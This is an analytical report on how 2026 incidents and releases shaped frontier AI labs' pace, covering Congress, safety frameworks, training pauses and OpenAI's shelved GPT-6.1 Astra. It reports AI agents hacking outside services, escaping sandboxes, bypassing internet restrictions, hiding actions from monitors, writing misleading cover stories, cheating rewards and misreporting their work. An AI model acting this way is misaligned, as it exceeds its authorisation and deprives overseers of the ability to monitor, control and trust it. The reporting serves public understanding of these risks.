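Congress also failed to pass a law on catastrophic risk after the release of ChatGPT. Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, held nine private forums with technology executives and other guests, which led to a 2024 report recommending at least $32 billion for AI. Hickok and Rotenberg (2026), in *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI*, partly blame the forums' secrecy for the lack of legislation, because neither the press nor the public learned much about the proposals. Schumer blamed Republicans for leaving the negotiations. Public hearings might have helped, but Congress passed no law on catastrophic risk in 2026 either, despite many public warnings.

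Committees also compete for control of the subject. Senator John Hickenlooper, a Colorado Democrat, proposed a select committee on AI in November, and Cruz replied that taking the issue away from existing committees "makes no sense", according to WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move quickly*.

Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, gave a simpler explanation. "We never do anything until we have a holy heck moment", he said, as quoted in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* (Stanciuc, 2026). Solender's examples fit this, since the last group of large bipartisan laws followed the pandemic and the attack on the Capitol. The July attack on Hugging Face did little damage, so it may not have been frightening enough.

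Congress moves faster on AI when it is dealing with a familiar harm or a foreign rival. On 9 November the Senate voted 73 to 25 to advance a bill on energy permits that would also protect households from the electricity costs of data centres. Later that month, after a scandal over Nvidia and China, House leaders of both parties supported adding limits on chip exports to the annual defence bill.

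## Whether releases change the direction of AI development

Congress passed no law on catastrophic risk in 2026, so the leading American laboratories still decided mostly for themselves how fast to build. They usually hurried when a rival released an impressive product. Misbehavior by their own models in tests sometimes slowed them down, but only for days or weeks.

### ChatGPT and the rush to release

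Google and Anthropic already had chatbots when OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, but neither had offered one to the public. Google had announced its LaMDA model in May 2021 and let few outsiders try it. Anthropic had trained a first version of Claude by the summer of 2022 and held it back, partly because it feared starting a race.

ChatGPT changed other AI companies' plans. In December 2022 Google's managers declared a "code red", as Grant and Metz (2022) reported in the New York Times article *A New Chat Bot Is a 'Code Red' for Google's Search Business*. Google announced its chatbot, Bard, on 6 February 2023. The next day Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, announced a version of its Bing search engine built on OpenAI's technology. Anthropic released Claude on 14 March, the same day OpenAI released GPT-4, and Baidu presented Ernie Bot two days later.

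At first, ChatGPT mainly changed when companies released what they already had, because nobody builds a leading language model from nothing in ten weeks. DeepSeek R1 had a clearer effect on what its rival OpenAI offered. A week after R1 came out in January 2025, Altman promised to bring some of OpenAI's releases forward. Within days he wrote that the company had been "on the wrong side of history" about open models. In August, OpenAI published its first open-weight language models since GPT-2.

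The 2023 pause letter had no comparable effect. The six-month pause it asked for would have lasted until late September. In April Altman said that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and wouldn't for some time, so the company may have met the letter's main demand for a while without agreeing to it. But Google merged its two main AI research groups that April, and on 10 May it announced that it was already training Gemini, which it later claimed beat GPT-4 on most benchmarks. Anthropic released Claude 2 in July.

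### A promise to pause, and its withdrawal

Laboratories accepted a conditional version of a pause. In September 2023 Anthropic published the first major safety framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, under which it would stop training a model if the company's safeguards fell short of what the model's abilities required. OpenAI published a framework that December, and Google DeepMind followed in May 2024. The same month, at a government summit in Seoul, 16 companies promised not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below their own thresholds. Governments probably did more than any model release to spread these policies, since Britain had also asked companies for them before the Bletchley summit.

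Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026 and dropped the pledge to pause whenever safeguards were inadequate. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Anthropic now publishes a "Frontier Safety Roadmap" with nonbinding goals for security, alignment, safeguards and policy.

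Anthropic had hoped that rivals would match its original promise and governments would turn it into law. gu-log's *Anthropic Tears Up Its Own Safety Promise* (2026), a critical blog post, sums up the company's reasoning as a refusal to follow rules that nobody else follows. If a careful developer stops alone, less careful ones may lead AI development.

According to the blog, OpenAI and Google published similar frameworks, but nobody else promised to stop training. That claim is too strong, given the Seoul promise and OpenAI's rule about halting development at its Critical level. But in April 2025 OpenAI wrote that it might relax its requirements if a rival released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. Under such a clause, one company's careless release can lead directly to weaker rules at another.

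gu-log finds Anthropic's reasoning pragmatic but "deeply unsettling". The new condition would certainly excuse the company most of the time, because leads at the frontier are short. GPT-5.5 matched Claude Mythos Preview on AISI's simulated company network 16 days after Anthropic announced its model. In the company's defence, a promise that it expected to break under pressure was worth little, and an honest statement of its policy lets governments see that they can't rely on it. Transformer, a publication about AI policy, headlined its article on the change *The end of voluntary pauses*. The headline was premature, since both OpenAI and Anthropic paused some training that summer.

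### What the laboratories stopped in 2026

Most of these pauses followed incidents in testing or training, and none began because a company had released a model. OpenAI's first pause also followed early evidence about a model it had not yet released.

| Company | What it stopped | For how long | What prompted it | Resumed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Reinforcement learning on its latest models meant for deployment | Two weeks | The July attack on Hugging Face and early findings about Astra | Yes, by 18 August |
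| OpenAI | Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | Until 28 August | The same | Yes |
| Anthropic | Outside cyber evaluations of unreleased models | No end date given on 31 August | Unauthorised actions by Claude models in tests | Not by 31 August |
| Anthropic | Higher-risk reinforcement learning environments | Several weeks | The same | Mostly; some remained on hold on 31 August |
| OpenAI | All training, evaluation and tool use of its most capable models | Up to 11 days | An agent in training got past internet restrictions | Yes, on 1 October, but not for that agent's model |
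| OpenAI | The public release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Permanently | Internal tests of the model's behaviour | No; GPT-6.2 Astra came out on 17 November |

Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported that OpenAI's agents had hacked four services besides Hugging Face in July. Immediately after the incident, OpenAI stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could run code or use tools that might reach the internet. It restored a limited way to run code fairly quickly, then checked each kind of work separately. Smaller training runs continued during the August pause. OpenAI wrote that the new security standards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", but gave no figures.

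Anthropic disclosed on 31 August that it had paused some of its AI training. Nolan (2026) described it as the second of the leading laboratories to reveal a pause in advanced training. OODA Loop's *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* reports that the pause covered only the riskier training environments and that most reinforcement learning had already resumed. The company wanted time to install real-time monitoring and strengthen the sealed environments in which its models work.

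The incidents behind Anthropic's pause complicate the argument that good containment would solve the problem. In three of them, models got onto the internet because of a faulty set-up at an outside evaluator, which better engineering could have prevented. But Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a fourth, in which AISI deliberately gave Claude Mythos 5 internet access and the model took a series of unauthorised actions. All these models ran without their usual cyber safeguards. Anthropic later admitted that its pre-release audits "did not warn us that misalignment of this severity was present".

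One change at Anthropic seems connected to a model announcement. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that the company moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and that some product teams stopped developing new features. According to Gizmodo's *Anthropic says it hit the brakes on AI testing following autonomous hacks*, the effort began in early April, when Anthropic decided to withhold Mythos Preview. That was almost four months before the company disclosed Claude's unauthorized actions.

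### The September pause

OpenAI's second pause was wider and shorter than its first. On 20 September, an agent that was supposed to have no live internet access found a gap in the company's restrictions and sent questions to a public chatbot. OpenAI stopped the agent's training run, then decided to stop all other training and evaluation of its most capable models and any use of those models with tools.

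Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) reports that OpenAI also abandoned the model involved, although the company said the reward signal had "already correctly penalised this behaviour". Khlaaf had blamed a faulty reward function for the kind of conduct seen in July. By OpenAI's account, the model misbehaved despite correct scoring, so a laboratory can't assume that fixing the rewards will stop the misbehaviour.

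The response also fell short of what OpenAI had described in August, when it said staff were expected to pause the activity if they couldn't rule out a false alarm within 30 minutes of a highest-priority alert. In September the run failed to stop automatically, people were confused about whether it should have, and somebody ended it by hand about two and a half hours after a reviewer acknowledged the alert. OpenAI may have given this alert a lower priority, but the delay is a reason to judge such promises by how they work in practice.

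During the pause, OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of its research systems. The agents found previously unknown flaws, escaped their sandboxes and reached the live internet. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company as saying it found no route agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors. OpenAI fixed the flaws and resumed training on 1 October. The 11 days are counted from when OpenAI stopped the first training run, so the wider pause may have been shorter.

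The public learned of the restart on 23 October, three weeks after it happened. A day earlier, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, had published a pilot review of OpenAI's internal systems. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that the reviewers found a flaw that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had patched every flaw that affected its production safeguards, but the reviewers had not verified the fixes.

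Some people suspected that caution was also convenient for OpenAI. Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, noted that when Altman discussed a coordinated pause with staff that month, demand for Astra was straining the company's computing power. OpenAI had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan. A company short of chips loses less by slowing its training. But that can't explain the August pause, which came before Astra's launch, and the September pause followed a specific, documented failure.

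### A shelved model and its replacement

In late September OpenAI cancelled the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. The company said the model wasn't good enough at "staying within scope and authorization" or at telling users what work it had done. A user might ask such a model to tidy a folder and find that it had also changed files elsewhere, or that it had reported the task as finished when part of it had failed.

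Barez had welcomed the decision, but he also told the Science Media Centre that training a model to do better on the tests that revealed a problem doesn't necessarily fix the cause. He wanted evidence that any improvement held beyond those tests.

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) noted that it came out days before Anthropic's shares began trading, while the two companies were competing for business customers. Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes OpenAI's findings that GPT-6.2 Astra and a smaller model, GPT-6.2 Sol, behaved about as well as GPT-6 Astra in most alignment tests but were more likely to leave out known obstacles when they reported on their work. OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 partly because of a similar fault. The published comparison is with GPT-6, so GPT-6.2 Astra may still be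 much better than GPT-6.1.

GPT-6.2 Astra was also better than GPT-6 Astra at evading chain-of-thought monitoring in some tests, and it showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested. It was the first model OpenAI released that met the company's High threshold for AI self-improvement. OpenAI added monitoring and alignment checks, but Mowshowitz doubted they would be enough "if it mattered most". Cancelling the release therefore delayed a product by several weeks but did not change what OpenAI was trying to build.

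### What staff told Axios

A week later, on 24 November, Mills (2026) reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that many employees no longer believed their companies' most powerful internal models could be released safely. The article drew on more than two dozen sources familiar with the internal debates. Some thought researchers could solve the problem, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models.

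The sources said that during reinforcement learning, more capable models find more ways to earn rewards by cheating, including by getting around safeguards. They said the most advanced models also sometimes hid their reasoning or wrote a misleading "cover story" for the people monitoring it. In internal tests, according to the sources, the models had become difficult or even impossible to control. Employees also feared that executives would put profit first.

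An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow releases. An Anthropic spokesperson said the company might hold back "even when it costs us" and that it had delayed the initial training of a recent model to improve security. In the replies Mills reported, neither company denied that staff were worried.

Readers can't tell from the article how many sources worked at each company, how many worked on safety, or how many of their colleagues disagreed. Some of the people who described the debate over training worked at neither company. The article names no model that its sources considered uncontrollable and gives no test results. Two dozen people are a small group at companies that employ thousands, and worried employees are more likely to talk to a reporter than contented ones. But staff who reveal confidential work may lose their jobs, so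 their anonymity alone isn't a reason to doubt them.

Public evidence supports parts of the account. OpenAI had just published the finding about evading monitors, and Anthropic's Evan Hubinger had written under his own name that development was quickly becoming too fast to keep safe. The claim that models were sometimes impossible to control has less support, though agents escaped from their sandboxes in OpenAI's own tests during the September pause.

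IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn* noted that Anthropic's shares fell below their initial price for the first time on the morning the article appeared. News of the Nvidia scandal had broken the day before, so the fall can't show what investors thought of the warning. The commentator Andrew Curran said that attitudes among people he knew at the laboratories had begun to shift in June, as models became more persistent. If he is right, the change began before the July attack.

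### From releasing models to training them

Withholding GPT-2 made sense in 2019 because OpenAI was worried about misuse by people outside the company. By August 2026, OpenAI was writing that developing and testing models internally became riskier as the models became more capable.

OpenAI expanded its monitoring accordingly. Before July it had focused on the internal uses and training runs it considered most dangerous, and did not monitor every run in which a model used tools. Afterwards it required monitoring for all reinforcement learning and evaluations with tools for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. Detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every token and pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators. The *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has a separate chapter on the company's own use of the two models.

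Staff at both companies have discussed keeping future frontier models internal and selling products that use them for business, science or mathematics, without giving customers the full model. This would keep the strongest hacking tools from criminals, but it would not remove the danger that the July attack exposed. Anthropic's spokesperson acknowledged this: "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." The companies could still use these models to build their successors, and academics would have even less to examine than they had with Mythos Preview. People who fear concentrated power would also have more reason to object.

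Pachocki's proposal of 22 November goes further because his common limits would apply to development itself. Altman supported it and hoped the field could agree on such limits, according to NDTV Profit's *'Perplexity': Open AI's Chief Scientist Suggests Metric To Identify AI Development Limits* (2026). OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra five days earlier. Releasing the model and supporting limits are compatible if OpenAI will slow down only when others do, but Altman's support commits the company to nothing until developers agree on a first limit. Newman-Griffis had complained in September that the more AI companies talked about slowing down, "the less change we see".

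### Pace and money

OpenAI's release dates give a rough measure of how much its restraint slowed its products.

| Model | First access for outsiders in 2026 | Days since the previous one |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 23 April | |
| GPT-5.6 | 26 June | 64 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3 September | 69 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 17 November | 75 |

Despite two training pauses and a cancelled model, the gap between OpenAI's releases grew by only 11 days between April and November. The cancelled model, GPT-6.1, would have come out in October, so OpenAI had been about to speed up. However, companies choose their own version numbers, and GPT-6.2 may be a smaller advance than GPT-6 was.

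General capability indices are too coarse to show an effect. Epoch AI's index has risen by about 14 points a year, and OpenAI's two pauses lasted about 25 days in total. Even if the pauses had stopped all of OpenAI's progress, which they didn't, the company would have fallen about one point behind that trend (14 × 25/365). Estimates of Mythos Preview's score alone differ by two points. Progress inside the laboratories also continued. By late November an Anthropic mathematician had used an unreleased version of Claude to present a claimed proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a problem unsolved for more than 150 years.

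Investors didn't behave as if they expected a long slowdown. In share sales, they valued OpenAI at just under $30 billion in the spring of 2023 and $500 billion in October 2025. By November 2026 it was raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, although it had put off its public listing until 2027. That money can pay for better safeguards, but investors will also expect the company to keep releasing better models.

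Neither company has published what share of its research goes to safety. In July 2023 OpenAI promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then to a new team working on the control of superintelligence. The team's leaders left in May 2024 and OpenAI dissolved it. One of them, Jan Leike, wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". In August 2026 OpenAI said that monitoring its models required extra computing power equal to 20 per cent of what the models themselves were using. Monitoring had therefore become a substantial expense, but the figure does not measure how much OpenAI was spending on finding out why its models misbehave.
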